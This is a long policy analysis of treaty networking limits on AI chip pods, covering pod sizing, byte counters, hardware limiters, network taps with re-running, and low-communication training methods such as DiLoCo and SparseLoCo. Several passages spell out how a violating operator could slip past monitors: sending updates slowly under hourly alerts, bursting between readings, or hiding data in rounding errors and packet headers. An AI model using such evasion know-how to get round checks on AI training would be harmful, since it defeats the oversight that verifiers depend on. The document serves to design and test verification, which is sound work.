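Scher and Thiergart chose a pod size of 128 chips in 2024 to suit efficient inference. That size works well for a training threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but not for the 10^24 FLOP threshold in the draft treaty that Scher and other colleagues published a year later. It suits the draft's lower thresholds even less, because a pod of 128 H100s would reach the reporting level of 10^22 FLOP in a little over two days and the 10^23 FLOP ceiling for further training in 23 days.

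The size of the pod therefore has to follow from the training threshold as well:

largest pod = training threshold / (FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × shortest acceptable time)

A pod can hold at most sixteen H100s if negotiators want a training run of 10^24 FLOP to take at least five years, or forty if they accept two years. Training at 8 bits with the same utilisation would halve both chip limits.

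Small pods are less useful for inference. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a pod needs roughly enough chips to hold the model in memory, which was around ten for some of the best models in 2024. They expect bigger pods to be much more efficient, perhaps up to about 128 chips. The minimum has also risen. If Lucid Computing is right that Fable has 6 trillion parameters, storing them at 8 bits each takes 6 terabytes. That would fill the memory of 75 H100s before counting any working space, while a pod of sixteen H100s has 1.28 terabytes.

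A pod small enough for a threshold of 10^24 FLOP may be too small to run the largest models now in use. Negotiators could raise the threshold, give up efficient use of those models, or accept larger pods and check what happens inside them. Some governments might even want this limit on inference. Scher and Thiergart mention that pods of four chips would let a data center show that it wasn't running very large models.

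Large pods would still lengthen breakout time. An owner with 16,000 linked H100s could finish a training run of 10^24 FLOP in 44 hours. If the same chips were divided into 125 isolated pods, each pod could train its own model of that size, but it would take seven and a half months, which would give inspectors time to visit. But inspectors would need some way to examine the work inside a pod, since its outside traffic might look normal.

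The extra time also depends on the network limits staying in place. Scher and Thiergart see an advantage in equipment that operators can change, because governments may later want larger pods or decide that some training is safe. But such equipment also makes it easy to leave the treaty, and they cite the American withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal as a precedent. Once a government had reconnected its pods, its breakout time would be 44 hours again.

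### Limits on a whole facility or on internet service

A limit on a facility's outside connection would be simpler to install than limits on hundreds of pods. It would not stop training inside the building, so it makes sense only with a cap that keeps each building's computing capacity small.

AI companies have their own reason to limit outgoing traffic, which is to prevent thieves from copying their models. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Anthropic's security measures include such limits. Preventing theft requires a lower limit than preventing distributed training. If sending one gradient takes ten hours, ordinary training across sites is impractical, but a thief who needs ten hours to copy a model has to succeed only once. A thief can also compress the data more heavily. Scher and Thiergart cite preliminary work by Brown and Mazieka (2024) suggesting that an attacker could compress a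 model to about one bit per parameter, then repair the damage with further training. A distributed training run would need such repairs repeatedly, which would use up much of the time that the owner hoped to save.

A facility limit becomes less effective as the facility grows, because inference traffic increases with the number of chips but the size of a gradient doesn't. At 85 KB/s for every 128 chips, a site with 10,000 H100s would need 6.6 MB/s for inference. If several such sites trained Llama together using the same low-communication methods and exchanged updates as often as the pods did, each would send about 13 MB/s, only twice as much. A limit that slowed this training a hundredfold would leave enough bandwidth for inference on about 200 of the site's 10,000 chips. This is a strong reason to apply the limit to pods instead, unless the capacity cap is so low that a facility is no bigger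 than a pod.

The same problem affects small clusters on ordinary internet connections. Scher and Thiergart warn that a 500 Mb/s link, similar to a 5G phone connection, could be enough for a pod to take part in distributed training. They cite Ryabinin and colleagues (2023), who trained models of about one billion parameters over links of that speed while keeping the chips reasonably busy. To obstruct such training, governments would have to limit internet connections to well below hundreds of megabits per second. Homes, hospitals and businesses would lose fast service, though almost none of them take part in such training.

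The draft treaty instead treats slow internet links as a natural obstacle and sets the bandwidth threshold in its definition of a cluster above their speed. This is reasonable for ordinary training methods, since sixty sites with 1 Gb/s links would spend five years exchanging gradients. But if a violator could cut the traffic 10,000-fold, the exchange would take less than five hours, and the treaty would have to rely on finding the chips.

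### Costs to lawful users

Scher and Thiergart expect a well-chosen limit to hinder text serving only slightly, but other uses more. Loading a model like Llama under the limit would take 75 days, so they would let each pod use its fast link occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours.

A violator could use the same opportunity to exchange gradients. The danger seems modest, because Meta completed about 28,000 steps of Llama's training in the equivalent time, whereas the low-communication methods that Scher and Thiergart review exchange updates every few hundred steps. Still, the exception would be safer if it applied only to incoming data, because pods that train together must both send and receive data, while an operator loading a model does not need to send one out. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also suggest placing the model on a server that the verifier trusts, so that someone can check it before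 it enters the pod.

Images and video need more bandwidth than text. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's tests, a server that produced one image every two seconds sent up to 700 KB/s, nearly six times the 1 Mb/s limit. Incoming images can take even more bandwidth, up to 60 MB/s by Lucid Computing's estimate, which is 480 times the limit. Scher and Thiergart suggest that most pods could handle only text, while inspectors watched the others more closely. Alternatively, models could receive images and video but answer only in text, which would require a higher limit for incoming data. Either way, companies that sell image or video generation would lose business or have to accept closer inspection.

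A pod boundary in the wrong place would also slow down ordinary inference. To avoid this, the boundary has to enclose every server that holds part of the same copy of a model, which was twelve servers in LMSYS's DeepSeek system. Operators would then have less freedom to rearrange their servers when demand changes or a new model needs more chips.

Moving cached context between pods would become impractical. As a model reads a conversation, it stores intermediate results for every token, known as the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new token. Operators sometimes move this cache to another machine, for example when one group of chips reads requests and another writes the answers. For Llama 3.1 405B at 16-bit precision, the cache takes about 516 KB per token. The cache for a 10,000-token conversation is therefore about 5.2 GB, which would take more than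 eleven hours to send over a 1 Mb/s link.

The operator could send the text instead, which takes less than a fifth of a second, and have the other pod read it again. Each rereading uses about a quarter of a second of the pod's entire reading capacity. Over a conversation with hundreds of exchanges, the repeated work would add up unless the conversation stayed in one pod.

Lucid Computing's random router would rule out keeping a conversation in one pod between requests. Each request would probably go to a different pod from the last, so it would have to include the full conversation so far. An AI agent that searches the web or runs code would also need its tools outside the pod, and each result would come back as a new request. The company calls this its most burdensome requirement for model developers. It expects little difficulty for simple text services, but much more for developers who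 debug programs interactively, install software as they go or need direct access to stored data.

Scientific computing may be the hardest use to accommodate. In a weather simulation, each group of chips calculates conditions in one region of the atmosphere and exchanges results with its neighbours at every time step. A limit that blocked gradients would probably block much of this traffic too. Sarbakysh and Moskvin didn't test scientific computing or the research experiments that occupy many of the chips at AI companies.

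The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lists every supercomputer as a covered cluster, so scientific machines would already be monitored. Governments could exempt them from the networking limit, perhaps housing them in separate buildings with inspectors permanently on site. Those buildings would contain many chips with fast links, so inspectors would need another way to confirm that nobody was using the chips to train AI.

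## How can a networking limit be checked, and what have tests shown?

The party being checked (the prover) owns the cables, network cards and switches that a networking limit applies to, and has a reason to exceed the limit. Methods of checking the limit differ mainly in how much of that equipment the verifier has to trust and how much the verifier learns about the prover's business.

| Method | What the verifier has to trust | What the verifier learns |
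|---|---|---|
| Software counters | The prover's computers, staff and reports | How much data each server sends, and when |
| Attested counters | The maker of the security hardware, and the prover's list of links | The same |
| Limiters in network cards or switches | The limiter, and that no link bypasses it | Very little, unless the device also reports |
| Inspection of cables, with cameras | Its inspectors, cameras and seals | The site's equipment, layout and staff movements |
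| Network taps with partial re-running | Its own devices, and the physical security around them | Fingerprints of the traffic, and the result of each check |

### Software counters

Every network card already counts the bytes it sends and receives. Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose using these counts to check compliance with an agreed limit. The prover installs a small program, supplied by the verifier, on each server. The program reads the counters and sends the counts to a central database. The verifier examines the records and accepts that the prover has complied if traffic between every pair of servers stayed below the limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that this would take a couple of person-weeks of engineering and require no new hardware.

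The records contain the size and timing of transfers but not their content, which can stay encrypted. Even so, a competitor who saw the records could tell how busy a company's service is, because inference traffic rises and falls with demand. The records also reveal a model's approximate size when it is loaded. For example, a model with 70 billion parameters at 2 bytes each appears as a transfer of about 140 GB. Sarbakysh and Moskvin accept that some information about models could leak, but think the risk is easy to reduce.

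A bigger weakness is that the verifier's program runs on the prover's machines. The prover can alter the program, feed it false counts or edit the database. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their own version trivially spoofable and think an average developer could defeat it, and a state more easily still. They see it as a voluntary confidence-building measure within one country, which regulators could later make compulsory and back with outside checks.

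### A test on four chips

In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin published a test of these counters on two servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Each server had two 80 GB A100 GPUs, and the Ethernet link between the servers could carry 100 Gb/s (12.5 GB/s) in each direction.

For the forbidden activity, they trained two openly released models, Llama 3.1 8B and a Mixtral model with 3.7 billion parameters. They split each model across all four chips, so both parameters and gradients crossed the link at every step. Splitting a model this way takes somewhat more traffic than exchanging gradients alone. For the permitted activity, one model answered written requests, another generated 1,024-by-1,024-pixel images, and a third generated five-second videos.

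Training traffic between the servers averaged 2 to 3 GB/s. Text inference averaged around 10 KB/s, at least 200,000 times less. Image generation reached about 700 KB/s, while video needed less because the chips spent longer computing between bursts. Sarbakysh and Moskvin used these results, and what they call rough visual cues from the graphs, to choose two alerts, one for traffic above 1 MB/s, which is also their hard limit, and one for traffic above 2 GB in an hour.

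The table applies both alerts to the measured traffic, assuming that each constant rate continues for an hour.

| Traffic between the servers | Total in an hour | Over 1 MB/s? | Over 2 GB per hour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text inference, 10 KB/s | 0.04 GB | No | No |
| Image generation, 700 KB/s | 2.5 GB | No | Yes |
| Any use exactly at the limit, 1 MB/s | 3.6 GB | No | Yes |
| Ordinary training, 2 GB/s | 7,200 GB | Yes | Yes |

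The two thresholds are inconsistent. A prover sending at exactly 1 MB/s would set off the hourly alert after 33 minutes, because 2 GB per hour is an average of only 556 KB/s. Image generation at 700 KB/s would set it off after 48 minutes, though that figure is a peak and the average may have been lower. A busier server would send more. An hourly allowance of 3.6 GB would make the thresholds consistent and allow the image traffic in this test.

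Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tried to evade their own monitor with low-communication training. Each of the two servers trained its copy of Llama 3.1 8B alone for 500 steps before they combined their updates. Total traffic fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, and the steady stream became occasional spikes of 150 to 200 MB/s, with no traffic most of the time. The spikes were at least 150 times the 1 MB/s threshold, so the monitor still detected the run.

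In this simple evasion attempt, the servers sent each update as fast as they could. A more careful violator would send it slowly. At 2 GB per hour, sending 100 GB takes 50 hours and sets off neither alert. The ordinary run sent 10 TB at 2 GB/s, so it probably took about an hour and a half. On these figures, a violator could finish the same training undetected in about 36 times as long. Sarbakysh and Moskvin recognise that violators can accept slower training, but they expect reasonable limits to slow it roughly a hundredfold. Their thresholds would slow ordinary training by far more than that, since sending its 10 TB at 1 MB/s would take 116 days, but they fall short for this low-communication run. The slowdown would be greater for a pod with more chips, which would finish its 500 steps sooner and then wait just as long for the exchange.

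The monitor took a reading only every 15 seconds, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that a violator could send data between readings. In 15 seconds, the link could carry up to 187 GB, more than the whole low-communication run transferred. The hourly alert would catch such a burst, and they consider total volume a more reliable signal than momentary speed. More frequent readings would have required a custom monitor. A hard limit wouldn't have this problem, but their published results all come from monitoring rather than from training runs slowed by an enforced limit.

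The test was also far from commercial conditions. It used four chips and small models, without the fast links that usually connect chips in AI servers. The monitor covered only the connections used in the experiments, whereas a complete one would have to cover every network card and the separate networks that technicians use to manage servers. Sarbakysh and Moskvin expect similar results on better equipment. That seems likely for the contrast between ordinary training and text inference, which also follows from the size of a gradient. The test is much less useful for choosing a threshold for larger pods of newer chips.

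### Attested counters

A verifier can ask for proof that the counting program is the agreed one and that nobody changed its output. Many servers have a security chip that can sign a record of the software they are running. Some processors also have a trusted execution environment, a protected area where a program can run out of the operator's reach. Either feature would prevent the prover from simply editing the numbers.

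Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out that an attestation has to support the claims that the counts are genuine and that they cover every link between servers. A signature is good evidence that the counts are genuine but little evidence that they are complete, because a genuine count of the traffic on one cable leaves out whatever passes through another.

The verifier also has to trust whoever made the security hardware. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft of a system for rival states, Cankaya (2026) considers such trust unlikely. A government would have to believe that a commercial manufacturer had kept out foreign intelligence agencies, and also its own. Researchers have shown that someone can sabotage a chip during manufacture by changing the pattern of impurities in its silicon, which adds no components and is nearly impossible to detect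 even with an electron microscope. Cankaya adds that nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and failed with anything beyond extremely simple chips.

These objections matter less when a company reports to its own government. An American regulator might accept a signature from an American chip, but a Chinese inspector would have much less reason to.

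### Limiters in the network

A counter reports a violation after it happens, whereas a limiter holds back any data above the agreed rate. Operators could put limiters in network cards, in switches or at the boundary of each pod. With a limiter, the verifier must confirm that the device works and that the prover can't change its settings, but doesn't need a continuous report of the prover's traffic.

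Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that the engineering company Amodo built a prototype in 2026 that limits bandwidth for individual trays, the units that slide into a server cabinet. The prototype uses data processing units (DPUs), which are network cards with their own processors and memory, so they can control traffic separately from the server. Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider Amodo's success further evidence that networking limits are practical, but they give no speeds for the prototype and describe no attempts to defeat it. Separating the limiter from the server is an improvement on Sarbakysh and Moskvin's own software. However, if the prover's staff administer the DPU, they may be able to turn the limiter off.

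Lucid Computing suggests that the two sides share control by each building a limiter and routing all traffic through both. The slower limiter determines the speed, so neither side can raise the limit alone. The limiters need to measure only total volume, so the traffic can stay encrypted and the verifier needs no access to the model or to customers' requests. This arrangement is probably the most useful part of the company's proposal, and it would work just as well with a lower limit.

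Lucid Computing's own limit of 1 Gb/s per pod, averaged over a minute, would allow 450 GB per hour, which is 225 times the test's threshold for the hourly alert. At that rate, the entire 100 GB of the low-communication run could pass through in under 14 minutes. The design depends instead on the router that sends each request to a random pod, and on models being too big to train inside one pod.

A verifier would therefore have to check more than the limiter. Lucid Computing recommends that auditors periodically reshuffle which pods are behind which router. Suppose an operator had given each pod a particular part of a forbidden model. To restore that arrangement after a reshuffle, the operator would have to move 14 to 30 terabytes per pod, which would take roughly 30 to 70 hours at 1 Gb/s. If the auditors reshuffled every week, the operator would lose between a fifth and two fifths of its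 training time. The auditors would also have to check each pod's memory and storage, because a hidden stock of drives would let a pod hold more of the model.

Lucid Computing says its system can be deployed rapidly because it uses mature components, but the vendor hasn't yet completed the proof of concept that it plans to test against attackers. It presents the system as a first stage before full network taps, and doesn't claim to detect fine-tuning or reinforcement learning within one pod.

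### Cables, cameras and enclosures

Counters and limiters are useless if data can go around them. One undeclared 400 Gb/s cable between two pods could carry 400,000 times as much data as a 1 Mb/s limit allows. Inspectors therefore need to check the wiring, which they could do when they visit to count chips.

Because following the visible cables isn't enough, Lucid Computing would have someone open the servers at least once to look for undeclared network parts, especially wireless ones. The company would then protect the equipment with cameras, purpose-built enclosures and random spot inspections. Cankaya would also monitor who enters the building and which devices they touch. Sensors would detect suspicious radio or sound signals from the servers and send the verifier only alarms.

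Random inspection suits this problem fairly well, because large-scale cheating requires changes to many pods. Suppose an owner has 125 pods and secretly links 100 of them to train one model. Each of the 100 needs at least one hidden connection, so an inspector who opens three pods at random has a 99% chance of opening at least one altered pod. The inspector might still miss the connection, since an owner could disguise a transmitter as a power supply or disconnect it before the visit. Cameras help detect disconnection because they record anyone who works on the servers between inspections.

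Physical inspection exposes more of the prover's business than a byte counter does. Inspectors and cameras can see the type and number of chips, their connections and cooling, and possibly unannounced equipment. Cankaya suggests that the prover could require inspection teams whose members come from diverse backgrounds and watch each other. That would make it harder for one government to use a visit for spying.

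### Network taps and partial re-running

The volume of traffic doesn't show what the traffic is for. If two pods send equal amounts of text, one may be running an approved model and the other a banned one. An overview of AI verification by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) gives the example of states that want to confirm that powerful models are widely deployed only after their risks have been evaluated. A network tap could help them check this, because it copies the traffic so that someone can examine its content later.

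Giving the copy to a foreign inspector would expose customers' conversations and trade secrets, so Cankaya's design gives the verifier only hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, but with a good hash function, nobody can work out the data from its hash or find different data with the same hash.

A passive splitter at the boundary of each pod copies the light in the optical fibre. Splitters can be as simple as glass strands fused together, which both sides can inspect much more easily than a chip. The verifier's tap hashes the copied traffic in small groups of packets, without interpreting it, and sends the hashes to the verifier. A second splitter gives the prover a copy of everything the tap sends out, so the prover can calculate the same hashes and confirm that the tap isn't leaking anything else. The prover also stores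 the original traffic and lists what it claims each stretch contains.

Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random, and the prover must bring the matching data to a set of isolated computers inside the prover's own building. One belongs to the prover, one to the verifier and one to a third party, and each comes from a different supply chain. The computers check that the data match the hashes, then rerun the model on the recorded input and compare its output with the recorded output. The result of this check can leave the room only if it is the same on every computer. When there is no problem, it may be only the list of hashes the verifier chose.

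The verifier can re-run a random sample of the work, just as inspectors counting chips can open a sample of servers. If 1% of the work is illegal, about 300 random checks give a 95% chance of detecting it. If the share is 0.1%, about 3,000 checks are needed for the same chance. This agrees with Cankaya's estimate that checking becomes useful at hundreds to thousands of samples per audit period. A state cheating in secret would also have to avoid detection in every period.

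Re-running a model exactly is hard because chips round off numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the output. Cankaya proposes that the prover record the type of chip, the software, how the model was divided among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. With this information, other hardware can imitate the original order of additions. Cankaya has demonstrated this for a model with 4 billion parameters, using a program that he hasn't optimised for speed. If the imitation isn't exact, a prover could hide messages in the differences and pass them off as rounding errors.

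A prover could also hide information in other parts of network traffic, such as packet headers and the exact time each packet leaves. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a device that would process outgoing traffic to remove such hiding places. The paper presents a design and a feasibility assessment, not a finished device.

Cankaya would eventually like to replace the isolated computers with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to show that a calculation was correct without revealing the data. These proofs are currently very slow to produce. He cites a system that took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. The processing itself takes about 53 trillion operations, which an A100 can do in well under a second. Proofs could therefore cover only a small sample of the work.

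### What taps could catch inside a pod

A tap at a pod's boundary can't detect training that stays inside the pod, and a networking limit doesn't restrict such training either. Cankaya explains in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that a tap on the links between cabinets misses the traffic within each cabinet. To find hidden training, a verifier would have to compare the recorded inference with the amount of work the chips could have done. A pod that answered requests at half its normal rate would need an explanation, although low demand would be a valid one.

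Cankaya proposes challenging the pod's memory as an optional extra check. The verifier fills all the memory with random numbers and asks for some of them back within a short deadline. If the pod can answer, it has no room left for a hidden model. The pod couldn't serve customers during the filling, which would take tens of minutes for its working memory and hours for its drives. The method also relies on measuring whether an answer came from the pod itself or from a machine nearby, and Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a network probe can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

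### What the tap prototypes have shown

Sarbakysh and Moskvin credit Ulyssean in 2025 and Amodo in 2026 with prototypes that use physical taps, but they mention both only briefly and describe no results. Amodo has published detailed measurements of one component, the computer that hashes the copied traffic.

Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing* describes an attempt to hash everything on a 400 Gb/s link, or about 50 GB every second. Such a link can carry 595 million of the smallest packets per second. If each packet's hash were 64 bits long, two different packets would probably share a hash by chance within about nine seconds. The expected time before such a match is over a thousand years at 128 bits, so Amodo chose that length as the minimum.

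Amodo tested whether an ordinary server with 32 processor cores and a recent Nvidia DPU, the BlueField-3, could each hash live traffic at the full speed of the link. The server essentially kept up when packets were 1,500 bytes or larger, which Amodo considers realistic, but not when they were 64 to 512 bytes. The DPU was too slow with both methods Amodo tried. Its general-purpose processors never reached 400 Gb/s, and its encryption hardware levelled off at 162 Gb/s because every packet had to pass through the card's memory twice. A DPU may still be suitable for limiting traffic, which requires much less calculation than hashing.

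The result is encouraging but covers only the speed of one step. Amodo generated the traffic artificially and did not test whether an attacker could bypass or corrupt the device. Putting a server on every link would also take a lot of space, and the newest links are faster, at 800 gigabits or 1.6 terabits per second. Amodo plans to try programmable chips that could do the same job in a smaller device.

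A low networking limit would make taps much more practical. A 400 Gb/s link at full speed carries about 4,300 terabytes a day in each direction, and the prover would have to store this traffic or be able to reproduce it. Under Lucid Computing's limit of 1 Gb/s, the maximum is about 11 terabytes a day per pod, and under a limit of 1 Mb/s it is 11 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. One server could probably hash the traffic of many pods. Each method also partly compensates for the other's weaknesses, since a limit reduces the damage if someone fools the tap, and a tap can reveal forbidden uses that stay within the limit.

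Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* summarises a progress report that Amodo maintains on the technology for taps and re-running. The algorithms have advanced significantly, but Amodo rates several other parts as not on track, including the security of the computers that re-run the work, physical security, and ways to ensure that taps are installed correctly. Attack tests of the re-running step haven't started. Lucid Computing has an interest in this assessment because it wants to build the facility for such tests.

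## Which kinds of training could stay under a networking limit?

A networking limit obstructs training because ordinary methods send a gradient as large as the model at every step. Machine-learning researchers already want to cut this traffic because it makes large clusters expensive and keeps people with scattered chips from pooling them. Since 2023 they have published several low-communication training methods, in which separate groups of chips work alone for many steps and then exchange small updates. In one public run in 2026, each participant sent about 2,200 times less data than ordinary training would have required. Whether a limit can still work depends on how low it is and what kind of training a violator wants to do.

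### How groups of chips can train with less traffic

Most of these methods build on DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues published in 2023. Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, describe how it works. All the groups begin a round with identical copies of the model. Each group trains its copy on its own share of the data for a set number of steps, H, without contacting the others. It then subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with, and the groups average these differences:

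average change = sum of every group's (old parameters − new parameters) / number of groups

A second optimiser uses the average to update the shared model, and every group starts the next round from the result. This optimiser has momentum, meaning that each update partly follows the direction of earlier rounds. In the 2023 experiments, momentum produced a much better model than simply averaging the copies.

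Averaging works in DiLoCo because the copies start every round from the same point and have little time to drift apart. It would fail for sixty models that had trained separately for a month. The difference each group sends is as large as one gradient but covers H steps of training, so total traffic falls by a factor of H. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), a review of the field, the DiLoCo experiments used up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of performance.

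The efficiency loss grows with the number of groups. Epoch AI cites a scaling study by Charles and colleagues (2025) in which going from one group to eight had the same effect as dividing the training computation by 1.5. If each further eightfold increase in groups adds another factor of 1.5, 10,000 groups would need about six times as many FLOP as a single cluster, and the sixty small sites in the earlier example would need about 2.2 times as many. This is a long extrapolation from eight groups, but a government could afford that much extra computation.

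DiLoCo lowers total traffic but not peak traffic, because each group still sends a whole model's worth of data at once and waits for the reply. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) divides the model into fragments and exchanges them at different steps. The chips keep training while a fragment is in transit and apply the averaged result a few steps late, which does little harm if the delay is short. Epoch AI estimates the combined saving at a hundredfold when the groups also send 4-bit numbers. This steadier traffic would lack the spikes that Sarbakysh and Moskvin used to detect plain DiLoCo in their test.

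In Decoupled DiLoCo, the 2026 version, the groups also don't wait for each other. A central program collects each fragment from whichever groups are ready, gives more weight to groups that have processed more data, and sends back the updated fragment. If one group breaks down, the others keep training.

Developers can also make each update smaller. Quantisation stores every number in fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 32. Sparsification sends only some of the changes, usually the largest. Both make the update less accurate, so many systems use error feedback, in which each group records what it left out and adds it to a later update.

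Other researchers have worked on pipelines, where each site holds only some of the model's layers. Epoch AI reports that Pluralis Research compressed the activations sent between sites by up to a hundredfold and trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way. With a hundredfold reduction in the Llama example, 5.2 GB would still cross each boundary between sites at every step. Sending that data for all the steps of a 10^24 FLOP run would take four months at 100 Mb/s and 34 years at 1 Mb/s.

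*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) describes a method that gives each block of layers its own training objective, so that a site can train its block without the others. Toth and Oprisa have tested the training only on a small text model, where it performed almost as well as ordinary training. If it worked for large models, a treaty's memory threshold would be less of an obstacle to small sites that want to share one model.

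### What the published runs have achieved

The table compares four runs, with total FLOP estimated at six operations per parameter per token. Prime Intellect organised INTELLECT-1, and Nous Research organised Consilience. Google carried out the Decoupled DiLoCo test, and Covenant AI led Covenant-72B.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Total FLOP | What each group exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | About 10 GB every 100 steps |
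| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | A compressed update every step |
| Decoupled DiLoCo test (2026) | 5 billion | 1 trillion | 3 × 10^22 | About 1/24 of the model every step |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | About 2 GB every 30 steps |

Google's Decoupled DiLoCo test is the best controlled, because Google also trained the same model in the ordinary way for comparison. With eight groups, the model averaged 69.8 on tests of text and 58.8 on tests of images, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for the ordinary version. Models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters also matched their ordinary counterparts.

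The team mainly wanted to keep training going when chips fail. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent failures, 88% of the available chip time went to useful work when the chips were split into eight separate groups, compared with 58% in a single cluster. Groups with different generations of chips could also train together. These are lawful commercial benefits, so companies will probably keep improving the methods even if no one wants to evade a treaty.

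Google DeepMind (2026) also used Decoupled DiLoCo to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 Gb/s. This shows that the method can work over long distances, but the links were at least 2,000 times as fast as the 1 Mb/s limit that Scher and Thiergart suggest for a pod.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports a training run that used ordinary internet connections and open participation. In March 2026, the team described it as the largest collaborative run of its kind so far. Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. In each round, the chips trained for 20 minutes (30 steps) and then exchanged updates. An average round had about 17 participants.

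The run compressed its updates with SparseLoCo, a method that *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) also reports using for smaller models over the internet. For every 4,096 numbers in an update, a participant sends the 64 largest, with 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. That takes 896 bits, which is 146 times less than sending every number at 32 bits and 73 times less than sending the 16-bit gradients in the earlier calculations. Participants exchanged updates once every 30 steps, so each sent 30 × 73, or about 2,200, times less data than in ordinary training.

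Lidin and colleagues report that an exchange took 70 seconds on average, with uploads limited to 110 Mb/s and downloads to 500 Mb/s. On those figures, the chips were training 94.5% of the time. The 70-second average is hard to reconcile with the size of the updates. A 2 GB update takes 143 seconds to upload at 110 Mb/s, and downloading nineteen others at 500 Mb/s takes about ten minutes. Participants may have had faster connections than these limits. Even if each exchange took twelve minutes, the chips would have been training more than 60% of the time.

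The model's quality was respectable. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, while two models of similar size trained on ordinary clusters, LLM360 K2 and LLaMA-2-70B, scored 65.5 and 65.6. It did somewhat worse than both on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't controlled. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and better training data may have helped the newer model.

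Earlier training runs over the internet did much worse. On MMLU, INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7 and Consilience scored 24.2, where guessing among four answers would score about 25. The data or the tuning could be responsible, so these scores don't show how much the low-communication methods reduced quality.

Training Covenant-72B took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is about half of what the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow for one model but far above the treaty's reporting threshold. Each participant's eight B200s were about as fast as 18 H100s, so they would also have counted as a covered chip cluster under the draft.

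### How far behind the largest models these runs are

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the computing used to train the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B falls within that range, so it did not close the gap.

The computing used for training over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while the computing used for the largest models has recently grown about fivefold a year. If both trends held, internet training would catch up in around five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen before 2030, mainly because volunteers would struggle to assemble enough chips.

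Epoch AI uses two existing networks to estimate how large volunteers' training runs over the internet could get. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, could deliver about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days at its peak speed. The Bitcoin network's equipment cost roughly $30 billion, which could pay for a site able to train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI infers that internet runs could grow by a factor of 50 to 5,000, and says the current pace could therefore last three to six years. At 20-fold a year, however, even 5,000-fold growth would take less than three years.

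Epoch AI is more optimistic about the technology. It calculates that stronger compression would have let the organisers of INTELLECT-1 train a model with 64 times as much computing, and that sending updates during computation would have quadrupled that. The two changes together would allow a run of about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, fifteen times the draft treaty's ceiling. Epoch AI warns that researchers have not tested many of the techniques at scale or in combination, and expects some to fail.

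The shortage of volunteers would do little to stop a government that already owns hundreds of thousands of chips. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) call training "distributed" when one organisation links several sites and "decentralised" when a community contributes the chips. A treaty violator would more likely be a single organisation. Large AI companies already train across sites, and the paper gives GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as examples.

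Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a much larger version, a 10-gigawatt run on a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres. It predicts that developers will build bigger individual sites first. A treaty that capped the size of each site would give them a reason to link sites sooner.

### Internet speeds and stricter limits

Two sources seem to disagree about whether slow links can still prevent training, but they consider different speeds. Epoch AI doesn't expect bandwidth to constrain internet training any time soon, but it is writing about ordinary internet connections and takes 60 Mb/s as a typical consumer upload speed. Sarbakysh and Moskvin, who want to slow links deliberately to around 1 to 10 Mb/s, conclude that a networking limit withstands basic attempts at evasion, including DiLoCo.

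The difference matters a great deal for the 405-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows the total time one group would spend sending updates during a 10^24 FLOP run, assuming 25,700 steps, as before, and 810 GB per uncompressed update.

| Method | Data per exchange | At 100 Mb/s | At 1 Mb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 810 GB | 53 years | 5,300 years |
| Exchange every 100 steps | 810 GB | 6 months | 53 years |
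| Covenant's savings: every 30 steps, 73-fold compression | 11 GB | 9 days | 2.4 years |
| Scher and Thiergart's allowance: every 100 steps, 100-fold compression | 8 GB | 46 hours | 6 months |

The run takes at least as long as the sending time, however many groups take part. Suppose an owner has 125 pods of 128 H100s, which could complete the run in 44 hours of computation if fast links joined them. At 100 Mb/s, with the savings in the last two rows, the owner could finish in two to eleven days, depending on the method and on how much of the exchange happens during computation. Extra training to make up for using so many groups might double or triple that time, but the limit would still only delay the run.

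At 1 Mb/s, sending the updates alone would take at least six months, even with communication savings that nobody has demonstrated at this scale. One pod training alone would take seven and a half months and need no links to other pods. The owner of 125 pods would therefore gain little by connecting them, which is the purpose of a networking limit.

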